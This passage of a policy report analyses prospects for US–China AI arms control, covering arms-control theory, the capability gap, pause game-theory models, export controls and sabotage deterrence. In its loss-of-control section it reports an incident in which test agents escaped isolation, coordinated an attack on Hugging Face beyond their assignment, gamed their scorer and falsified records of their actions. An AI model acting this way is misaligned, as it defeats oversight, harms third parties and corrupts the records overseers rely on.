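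An example with invented numbers shows why this might lead to a treaty. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 60 points to a government, and a rival with a strong incentive to cheat always does. With no checks, cheating does 100 points of damage to the government. Exchanging reports imposes a burden of 7 points and cuts the damage to 50. Inspections impose a burden of 20, including the harm from exposed secrets, but cut the damage to 10. If *p* is the chance of facing a cheat, the expected value of an agreement is 60 × (1 − *p*) − *p* × damage − the burden of checking. Having no agreement is worth zero.

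| Chance that the rival would cheat | No checks | Reports | Inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −84 | −46 | −23 | No agreement |
| 50% | −20 | −2 | +5 | Treaty with inspections |
| 20% | +28 | +31 | +26 | Written agreement with reports |
| 10% | +44 | +42 | +33 | Informal restraint |

Vaynman calls the move down from 90 per cent "risking" and the move up from 10 per cent "hedging". Risking leads to a closely monitored treaty. In hedging, a government that had relied on an informal understanding starts to want a written agreement with light checks. In both cases, growing doubt produces an agreement where none existed.

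In her 2014 dissertation, Vaynman tested her model on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. After she controlled for other influences, leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely. The kind of monitoring depended on the two states' past relations, as she had expected.

Her main case of risking is the INF Treaty. After the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a new missile with several warheads, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) decided in 1979 to respond with American missiles in Europe, partly to gain leverage in negotiations, according to Brookings (2016), a Washington think tank. Talks in the early 1980s failed. After Gorbachev took power in 1985, neither side knew whether the other had really changed. American officials became less certain of what the Soviet Union wanted. Soviet officials had their own reasons for uncertainty, and late in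 1986 Gorbachev's advisers studied Reagan's falling popularity, the scandal over his officials' secret arms sales to Iran, and his party's losses in the midterm elections.

The treaty did not depend on Soviet compliance with earlier agreements either. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that the United States signed it while the Soviet Union was violating the ABM Treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk. But they also report that Soviet leaders had become less anxious about secrecy by the mid-1980s. That made inspections easier for Moscow to accept, and could explain much of the breakthrough even if American beliefs had not changed.

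Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that fear leads governments to negotiate. They do so when they see how much harm the lack of an agreement could do, as they did after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He admits that later scares fit this explanation less well. NATO's 1983 exercise Able Archer could have been mistaken for preparations for a real attack, but it is not clear that it made either the American or the Soviet government more willing to negotiate.

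### What these accounts imply for AI

If Maurer is right, the United States could accept equal limits on AI while it was ahead, provided that something at home already kept it from using its lead, as Congress did with missile defences. A law restricting large training runs might do this for AI. Even officials who wanted to beat China would then have a reason to bind China to the same rule. Kokotajlo's proposal to begin with American regulation would create this situation. The resulting agreement would probably leave research unrestricted and be easy to withdraw from.

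Cameron's work suggests that a president who values superiority might still sign under public pressure, or because the terms mainly constrained the rival. A cap on AI training that exempted whatever American companies did best would follow the pattern of START. But the weaker side has to consent. Gorbachev had reasons for giving way that had little to do with missiles, and Beijing would need equally pressing reasons to do the same.

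On Vaynman's theory, much depends on how sure American officials are that China would cheat. Dodge and Hochberg are close to the 90 per cent end. As long as the government shares their certainty, better ways of counting chips may not make a treaty worth the risk. A change of leadership in Beijing could make a heavily inspected treaty possible, even before anyone knew whether the new leaders were more cooperative. Upheaval in Washington could likewise make Beijing more open to such a treaty.

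These expectations conflict with the five conditions in several places. Maurer and Cameron leave room for a limit on AI while the United States leads, whereas anyone who thinks a peer rival is essential should expect none. Egel and Vaynman also deny that countries need rough parity before they want a deal. Nixon signed the ABM Treaty without believing in mutual vulnerability, and his government passed up the ban that would have been easier to verify because it wanted to keep testing. The accounts come closest to the five conditions on domestic politics, but in the ABM case Congress pushed a reluctant administration towards limits, whereas in the usual account a president wins over reluctant senators. Companies play almost no part in Maurer's or Cameron's explanation, which is a serious gap because companies own AI technology.

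### How much is hindsight?

Maurer can explain almost any treaty because he has three purposes to choose from. He can attribute equal terms to the pursuit of stability and unequal terms to the pursuit of advantage. His argument is stronger for the withdrawal clause and the right to test, since officials demanded both before anyone knew how things would turn out. But Laird and Packard expected Congress to fund more sites within a few years, so a withdrawal three decades later is hard to see as the completion of their plan.

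Cameron's tapes also date from before the outcome, though a president may perform for his advisers as well as for the public. His scoring of START is fair in that it starts from the positions of 1985, but the American advantage looks larger because the Soviet Union collapsed five months after the signing. At least one American win, the loose rules for counting bombers, came partly from Soviet expectations that proved wrong. Soviet air force officials had supported those rules because they expected to build more aircraft and cruise missiles of their own. They turned against the treaty in late 1991, when it became clear that the money would not come.

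Vaynman's account is the best protected against hindsight, because her statistical tests include cases in which rivals reached no agreement. But political upheaval is common, and it does not always lead to an agreement. The Soviet Union changed leaders in 1982, 1984 and 1985, and only the last change led to the INF Treaty, more than two years later. Vaynman discusses how Gorbachev's arrival differed from the earlier changes, but the difference is easier to see afterwards. Trump's return to office in 2025 did not save New START. Neither case refutes a theory about averages, but a negotiator could not use the theory to tell which change of leader to wait for.

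Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, nevertheless recommends Vaynman's book to policymakers because it gives them reason to look for openings for arms control in times of rapid change and mistrust. The resulting agreements may be modest. Vaynman counts hotlines as arms control, so a finding that upheaval makes agreements more likely does not show that it makes limits on weapons more likely.

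### Settling for confidence-building

Two weeks before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Lonergan (2026) argued in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that it is more useful to treat the dialogue and incident channel announced in September as confidence-building measures, and that they should not be judged as arms control. They would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance between them, and they came with no verification or enforcement.

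She argues that both governments expect AI to improve their intelligence, targeting and command of forces, and so are reluctant to hold back. Yet both worry about how AI could affect decisions on nuclear weapons, and China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation. Confidence-building measures would let them reduce that danger while they continued to compete.

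Others have proposed ways to do it. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled partly on the existing talks between the American and Chinese militaries about safety at sea. Tsinghua CISS, a university centre in Beijing, would start with misuse by criminals and other non-state groups, and include measures to reduce cyber incidents involving AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent exchanges between technical experts that don't require either side to give anything up. Limits on releasing models might follow, but only after the exchanges had restored some trust.

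These measures do not limit what the models can do. A working channel could prevent a war if the main danger is that one government mistakes an accident for an attack. But Scher and his colleagues believe the danger is a model that nobody can control, and in that case a message that it has escaped would come too late. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wanted the September meeting to discuss the pace of frontier development. It argued that important groups may not work on the problem until at least one of the two governments treats it as a priority or a possibility, and that an agreement needs mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust.

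The INF Treaty supports the think tank's view of trust, since the United States signed it while a Soviet violation was still unresolved. The superpowers also discussed limits without waiting for confidence-building to succeed. They negotiated their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents in the same talks that produced the 1972 missile limits.

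## Reciprocity when the United States is ahead

When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to arms limits in 1972, each had something comparable to give up. The United States is ahead in AI, so an equal limit would require it to give up more than China would. Whether Washington would accept such a limit depends on what it regards as equal terms, how big its lead is and how long it expects the lead to last.

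### Equal terms in 1946 and 1972

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, about nine of them. On 14 June its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, offered to give them up. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mining, and would inspect the rest. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of countries that broke the rules. The same rules would eventually bind every country, but the plan would take effect in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

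Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban the bomb, destroy their stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and abandon its own bomb programme while the Americans were still armed, and Gromyko's would have had the Americans disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. Neither government gave way. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the monopoly might last twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

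By 1972 the two arsenals were roughly equal, and the argument was about numbers. SALT I let the Soviet Union keep about 2,350 missile launchers and the United States about 1,700. Nixon's officials defended the difference because the agreement left out bombers, of which the United States had more, and because American missiles carried more warheads. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, objected and proposed an amendment to the resolution approving SALT I, asking the president to seek a later treaty that would not hold American long-range forces below the Soviet level. The Senate adopted it 56 to 35. It did not legally bind the president, but it showed him what senators would expect. In 1974 Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on a framework with the same ceiling for each country, 2,400 missile launchers and bombers.

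Baruch's kind of reciprocity would suit the country leading in AI. China would accept inspections and stop trying to catch up, while the United States kept its best models until the inspection system had been shown to work. China would have much the same reasons to refuse as the Soviet Union did. Jackson's kind would set the same ceiling for both countries. That requires a unit of measurement both sides accept, and there is no agreed unit even for measuring who is ahead.

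### How far behind is China?

Most estimates put the gap between American and Chinese models at four to nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. It compares models using the scale described in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The average predates the strongest Chinese models of 2026.

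The US government makes its own measurements of the gap through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind American models. CAISI's method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the values that best fit the test results, then looks for the date when American models had the same ability as the Chinese model.

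Other reports put the two countries almost level. Stanford University's annual AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service for investors, put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent.

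These figures can all be accurate, because some measure the gap in test scores and others measure it in months. When most models do well on a test, a gap of a few points can represent a long period of work. On three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, it solved 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.5.

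The measured gap depends as much on the choice of tests as on the unit. On the tests that DeepSeek reported itself, its model looked only about two months behind. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and they tend to publish its best results. CAISI is part of one of the competing governments, but it chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that the developers had not seen.

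The gap also differs by skill. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), this Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December overall, a lag of about six months, but in hacking it matched one from February, a lag of about four months.

The Chinese company Moonshot caused a bigger stir in July with Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in one ranking of skill at building web pages (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat OpenAI's model on 19 and Anthropic's on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models in hacking. Given 41 known flaws in the software that powers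 the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January, slightly more than the three months estimated the previous October. The study compares open and closed models, not countries, but many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. This also means that the United States' lead over China is at most a few months longer than its lead over anyone else with enough chips to run the models.

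None of these comparisons includes models that companies keep for their own use, so the true gap could be wider or narrower. It may also be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

The gap in compute is much larger, though the figures are rougher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, estimated in spring 2025 that about 75 per cent of the computing power in large AI clusters was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Its data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Still, a lead of only seven or eight months despite a five-to-one advantage in compute suggests that China makes up much of the difference through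 efficient methods and by learning from American work.

### What the leader would give up

The United States would give up little under an agreement to report incidents, because its companies could keep training models. American companies run most of the leading models, so they would probably have more incidents to report, and China might learn something from a report about what a model can do.

A duty to declare large training runs would demand more of the United States, because more American runs would cross the threshold. In return, the United States would get warning of a Chinese surge. Daley (2026) suggests in *Proving the Negative* that two rivals might both want that trade if both expected development to continue, neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and each would lose more by scrambling to answer a surprise than it gained from secrecy. A leader that expects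 a lasting, decisive advantage has no such motive, since giving warning would only weaken that advantage.

How much the United States gives up under a cap depends on the cap's terms. If both countries may advance to the same ceiling, the United States stops when it reaches the ceiling and China continues until it catches up. That satisfies Jackson's demand for equality but ends the American lead. A pause that freezes each country at its current level preserves the lead but prevents the United States from extending it. Under such a pause, China would be agreeing to stay behind, as the Soviet Union would have done for a time under Baruch's plan.

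How much the leading country will give up therefore depends on what it expects to happen without a deal. If American officials expect to stay ahead for a decade and gain a decisive advantage, accepting a cap means giving up that advantage. But if they expect China to catch up next year, they would be trading a lead they are about to lose for limits on what China can do next. A leader can misjudge this badly, as Groves did when he forecast that a lead with four years left would last twenty.

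Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also expects the incentives to depend heavily on the size of the gap, which he assumes will stay at about seven months. He suggests that a larger lead could change how the parties choose to end a limit. A leader worried mainly about the dangers of AI could then insist on a test of whether those dangers had fallen, even if the test was harder to verify than a fixed date.

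### When both countries would choose to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask when a pause on superintelligence would serve each country's own interest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, two countries each choose once whether to race or pause, and four variables determine the best choice:

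1. The capability gap measures how far the leader is ahead. A larger gap gives it a better chance of winning.
2. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
3. The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence falls on both countries. The model measures it against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1, so a cost of 5 is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
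4. Technological uncertainty covers whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build. The greater the uncertainty, the less a lead decides who wins.

A country that pauses to put safety first may still win, but more slowly than if it raced. Roussel and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe for both countries at 15 per cent if a racing country wins, based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. The surveys did not ask about a race between two countries, so the 15 per cent is an assumption informed by expert opinion.

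The model has four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony", losing control would be so harmful that both countries pause. In "Preemption", both race because each fears its rival's victory more than a catastrophe. In "Trust", each pauses only if it is sure that the other will. In "Subversion", the leader pauses, but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

In one example, two countries are equally capable, uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale), the winner takes everything and the cost is 5. If both pause, each can expect a payoff of 0.50. If both race, each gets −0.33. If only one races, it gets 0.08 and the other gets −0.43. Each country does best by copying its rival, so this is a case of Trust. A pause would hold if each country expected the other to pause, but a race would also continue, because a country that paused alone would do worse.

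Roussel and colleagues conclude that racing prevails near parity, because that is where cutting corners is most tempting. Their formulas show a more complicated pattern. With the other settings unchanged, a growing lead moves the thresholds like this:

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Cost above which a mutual pause can hold | Cost above which the leader pauses even if its rival races |
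|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 88% | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Parity favours racing in the sense that neither country would pause first unless the cost exceeded 8.9, so a race between equals could continue even when both greatly feared the result. But a mutual pause could hold from a cost of only 1.6 if each country had good reason to trust the other, which verification is meant to provide. A lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. In the bottom row, the leader pauses and the laggard races at costs between 1.4 and 3.6.

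Nothing in the model converts a seven-month lag into a chance of winning, so it does not show which row describes the United States and China. It also treats the decision as a single choice, with no inspections and no opportunity to change course. China may see less to gain from winning the race, which in the model would make it more willing to pause. The China specialist Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

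### How long a pause could hold

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers what would happen if both countries agreed to pause but either could cheat. In his main example, the follower is six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because at first 81 per cent of its progress comes from methods that spread from the leader. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

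During the pause both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and catches up faster. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started two years later. The visible gap between the countries would stay the same, but the leader would have less time to respond.

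Whether the agreement survives depends on the price of catching a cheat in time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. A cheat caught in time also ends up with 1.0, because its rival resumes development. Suppose monitors make *m* discoveries a month on average and the response window is *w* months. The chance that a cheat escapes is then e^(−*mw*), and complying is at least as good as cheating if

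2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*), which means *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

Monitoring that makes *m* discoveries a month lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, discoveries a month. Dividing 0.383 by that number gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the follower could catch up in less time than that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would outweigh the benefit of cooperating. The follower's catch-up time falls to this threshold at month 18.9 of the pause, and after that the agreement is no longer worthwhile.

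| Change to the example | When the agreement stops paying |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and monitors verify it | Month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

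In the last case, the follower is still six months behind in capability, but it relies entirely on its own research and would catch up in 4.4 months. That is shorter than the critical window, so no agreement could start unless monitoring became cheaper. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and an agreement could start.

Many of the inputs are assumptions. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the model calculates the 81 per cent from them. The lag is close to what Epoch AI and CAISI have measured, but nobody has observed how long China would need to catch up with a leader that had halted. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost to illustrate the argument, and gave the follower a fixed 12-month window to respond if the leader cheats. The monitoring cost covers only resources, not any secrets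 that inspectors might learn.

He also assumes that a cheating follower would gain a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. In the same model, a follower that cheated from the first day would pull ahead, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced systems first. If only the final result matters, the follower would gain little by cheating.

The dates also change sharply when Gan uses the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At first the leader would fear a race too much to end the pause, so its threat to do so would not deter anyone. Safety research during the pause would gradually make the threat believable, but the agreement would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The dates are therefore weak evidence about a real treaty. The finding that a growing stock of chips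 shortens the response window depends less on the choice of payoffs.

In the model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone also reduces the risk almost as much as a mutual pause of the same length. The chance of catastrophe falls from 80 per cent to 29 per cent if only the leader pauses, and to 27 per cent if both countries do. This assumes that whichever country finishes first can remove the danger from the other's AI. But the follower would overtake the leader after 12 months, so a longer pause needs the follower's consent.

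### Does a lead help or hurt?

The historical cases suggest that parity makes agreement easier. The United States could not win acceptance for a plan for atomic control while it had a monopoly, but it did reach limits with the Soviet Union once the Soviets had caught up, and Congress then insisted on equal limits. In Gan's example, by contrast, a clear lead in compute makes a pause possible, and equal compute rules it out.

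Part of the conflict arises because the evidence concerns two different questions. The events of 1946 and 1972 concern whether rivals would accept terms. Gan mostly asks whether they would keep them, and his main example assumes that a race would give both countries equal shares of control. If the leader would instead win 60 per cent of the control, the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 2.9 rather than month 18.9. The follower then gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to break out. The same American lead would give Washington more time to respond to a breach but give Beijing less reason to comply. The thresholds in Roussel and colleagues' model also move in opposite directions as the lead grows.

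Nuclear weapons and AI may also differ in how much a small breach matters. Once each superpower could destroy the other many times over, a few dozen hidden missiles changed little, so equality made cheating less dangerous. In AI, if two countries stop at the same level, any secret progress puts one of them ahead. Gan finds that an agreement between equals can last only if a small lead is not decisive. If a country that cheats would need the equivalent of 12 months' progress to gain a decisive advantage, the agreement is worth keeping until month 12.4, but if six months' progress would be enough, the agreement never starts.

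The historical evidence for parity is thin as well. Stalin had reasons besides the American monopoly to reject Baruch's plan, including his dislike of foreign inspectors. One failure under a monopoly and one success near parity cannot show that parity made the difference. The evidence fits a more limited claim, that a small and insecure lead may be better for an agreement than a commanding one. A small lead gives the United States some time to respond to cheating but little hope of winning outright. A lead of seven or eight months might be small enough, but only if American officials considered it small.

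### Export controls as the alternative

A leading country can also try to preserve its lead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, grant that an agreement may be unnecessary in the short term if the United States combines strong export controls on chips with very strong protection against the theft of its models. The government could then regulate American companies without worrying that someone else would build the same systems. Unlike Dodge and Hochberg's alternative to an agreement, this one includes restraint at home.

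Gan's model suggests that restricting chips alone would delay the follower only slightly. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Halving the spread of methods from the leader has about twice the effect, raising the time to 14.9 months. These results follow from the assumption that the follower gets most of its early progress by copying. The model leaves out what each policy would cost and whether it would work.

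It is not yet clear how well the controls work. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average. The gap might have been much smaller without the controls, or the controls may have pushed Chinese companies towards methods that need less compute. Bloomberg Intelligence describes these companies as taking a leaner approach than their American rivals, perhaps with somewhat lower performance.

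Export controls could also make a later agreement easier to keep. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose cooperation inspectors would need. The controls also preserve the difference in compute that gives the leader time to respond in Gan's example. But China would probably demand an end to the controls in exchange for a deal. Lifting them would be worth less to Beijing once it could make enough good chips of its own, so Washington may gain most by trading the controls away while they still limit China's supply.

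### An agreement that mainly monitors the United States

Scher and Thiergart also describe a future in which the leader accepts most of the inspections. In early 2026, an American company working with the government builds an AI that can do almost any job a person can do remotely. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, and no other country manages to steal the system. China fears that the Americans will use the system to develop superintelligence and threatens war unless they stop. To avoid a war that could go nuclear, the two governments agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly. Because China has few chips, most of the monitoring takes place in the United States. China might also receive the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains.

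Scher and Thiergart present this as a plausible story, not their main prediction, and the 80 per cent figure is part of the story. The date they gave has passed without such a crisis. In their scenario, the country that is ahead opens its sites first, which reverses Baruch's order. The scenario also reverses the usual American complaint about arms control, that the other side will hide what it is doing.

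Such an agreement could still set the same formal terms for both countries. If it covered every site with more than a certain number of chips, the same threshold would apply to both, but most of the sites would be American. Jackson objected to unequal ceilings, which this treaty would not have, so its critics would have to object to unequal burdens instead.

The harder problem is that Chinese companies could keep closing the gap if inspectors slowed only the American programme. In Gan's example, they would overtake a halted leader after 12 months. The United States might accept a one-sided arrangement for a few months to get through a crisis, but it would need inspectors in China too if the arrangement lasted longer.

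## Whether both countries are vulnerable to AI

A lead in weapons gives little protection to a country that its rival can still destroy. For much of the Cold War the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in submarines, computers and missile accuracy, but a Soviet attack would still have killed tens of millions of Americans. The standard explanation of nuclear arms control starts from that vulnerability. An AI agreement would similarly need both countries to face a harm that neither could avoid on its own and that their leaders took seriously.

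### How nuclear vulnerability made limits worthwhile

A nuclear state can deter an attack if it can survive a first strike and still destroy the attacker's cities. Strategists call the weapons it would have left a secure second-strike force. Submarines at sea, missiles on trucks and bombers in the air are suited to this role because an attacker would have to find and hit them all at about the same time. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), stresses that a state can use nuclear weapons against a country's people without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its warheads make it very dangerous to invade.

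When both rivals have such forces, neither can win a nuclear war, so neither should start one. This is mutual assured destruction, or MAD. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) dates it from the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union had closed much of the gap with the United States.

A missile defence can make matters worse. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and expects 200 to survive a surprise attack. If its rival builds a defence that can stop 150, only 50 would get through, and in a crisis the rival might decide that striking first was worth the damage. To get 200 through again, the country needs 350 to survive, which means having 1,750 in all. The extra 750 could also destroy the rival's missiles in a first strike, so the rival builds more too, and both countries have spent a great deal without becoming safer.

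Russia seems to have reacted in roughly this way after the United States left the ABM Treaty. Fearon thinks Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences, which cannot stop such a weapon.

A limit on defences breaks the cycle and saves both countries money. Neither gives up its security, because each can still retaliate with the forces it has. That was the public case for the ABM Treaty, although some officials who shaped the American terms had other motives.

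### American planners kept looking for a way out

MAD was a more accurate description of the situation than of American policy. The presidents Cameron writes about still wanted superiority, and Fujimoto and Benz note that both superpowers kept seeking an advantage through bigger weapons, more warheads on each missile and better defences. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed a directive that gave more weight to striking Soviet leaders and military forces. Three years later Reagan announced a research programme meant to make nuclear missiles useless.

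Some scholars conclude that Washington never fully accepted its vulnerability. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that nuclear rivals keep competing because they do not trust the stalemate to last. Austin Long and Brendan Green described in 2015 how the United States had tracked Soviet missile submarines and mobile missiles, which Moscow relied on to survive a first strike.

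Fearon would reply that none of this could have given a president confidence in a first strike, because thousands of untested steps would all have had to work. Both views can be right. American planners may have kept trying to escape vulnerability even though they couldn't, which would explain why they signed limits but protected their research. If so, a government could accept limits on AI even if it thought the race could eventually be won, as long as it saw no way to win soon.

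### Four possible equivalents

Writers on AI have suggested at least four dangers that might play the part of nuclear attack. They compare with it roughly like this:

| Danger | Would it harm both countries? | Could one country escape it alone? | Do leaders act as if they believe in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | Yes | No, despite decades of effort | Largely |
| Loss of control over an advanced AI | Yes, if the AI could spread or resist shutdown | Partly, by restraining its own companies | Very little |
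| Sabotage of AI projects | Yes, but the United States has more to lose | Partly, by protecting its data centres | No government has announced such a policy |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Yes, but unevenly | Partly, through better defences | Yes |
| Loss of nuclear deterrents | No, mainly the country that is behind | Probably, by hiding and protecting its weapons | Unclear |

### Loss of control

The best evidence that a leading company can lose control of its AI comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000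 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

The agents' aim seems to have been mundane. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and the attack grew out of their efforts to fool the program that scored their work. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment. They also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records METR assessed contained falsified passages, all small.

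METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from another organisation to OpenAI for six days. Their counts are approximate because they relied heavily on AI tools to read the records and OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, but the basic facts are not in dispute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in.

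The incident harmed one company and did not affect China, and activity dropped off once many of the agents' runs had ended. To endanger both countries, a system would have to be able to keep itself running elsewhere.

If such a system did escape, it would harm both countries, as nuclear war would. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney points out that an American AI that seized power would be as bad for China as American domination.

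The Soviet nuclear threat came from abroad, but an uncontrolled AI could come from an American company. The United States could therefore reduce the risk by regulating its own companies, without China's consent. In Gan's model, a pause by the leader alone removes most of the danger, but only while the leader stays ahead. As Chinese companies approach the frontier, the United States can achieve less alone and needs an agreement more.

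### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to create the vulnerability by being ready to sabotage each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argue that no great power would let a rival reach superintelligence alone, because the winner might dominate everyone else. A state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project. It could start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If both countries knew this, neither would try to race ahead. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

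Under MAIM, countries threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack, as they do under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors.

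The closest parallel in nuclear arms control is the ABM Treaty. MAIM depends on each country's data centres staying exposed, so its supporters advise governments not to protect them in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists other steps that anyone who wanted the arrangement to work would take, such as building data centres far from cities and military bases and stopping short of the strongest possible cybersecurity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that stability requires each side to be able to see and disrupt what the other is doing.

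Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a country that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a rival could limit its threat to the riskiest methods, which would leave the country a safer project to protect. Even a country determined to race would have to divert money from research to defences.

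The timing is also in doubt. David Abecassis, who later helped draft the treaty by Scher and colleagues, fears that recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond (*Refining MAIM*, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are only months apart. If neither could, they would have little reason to attack.

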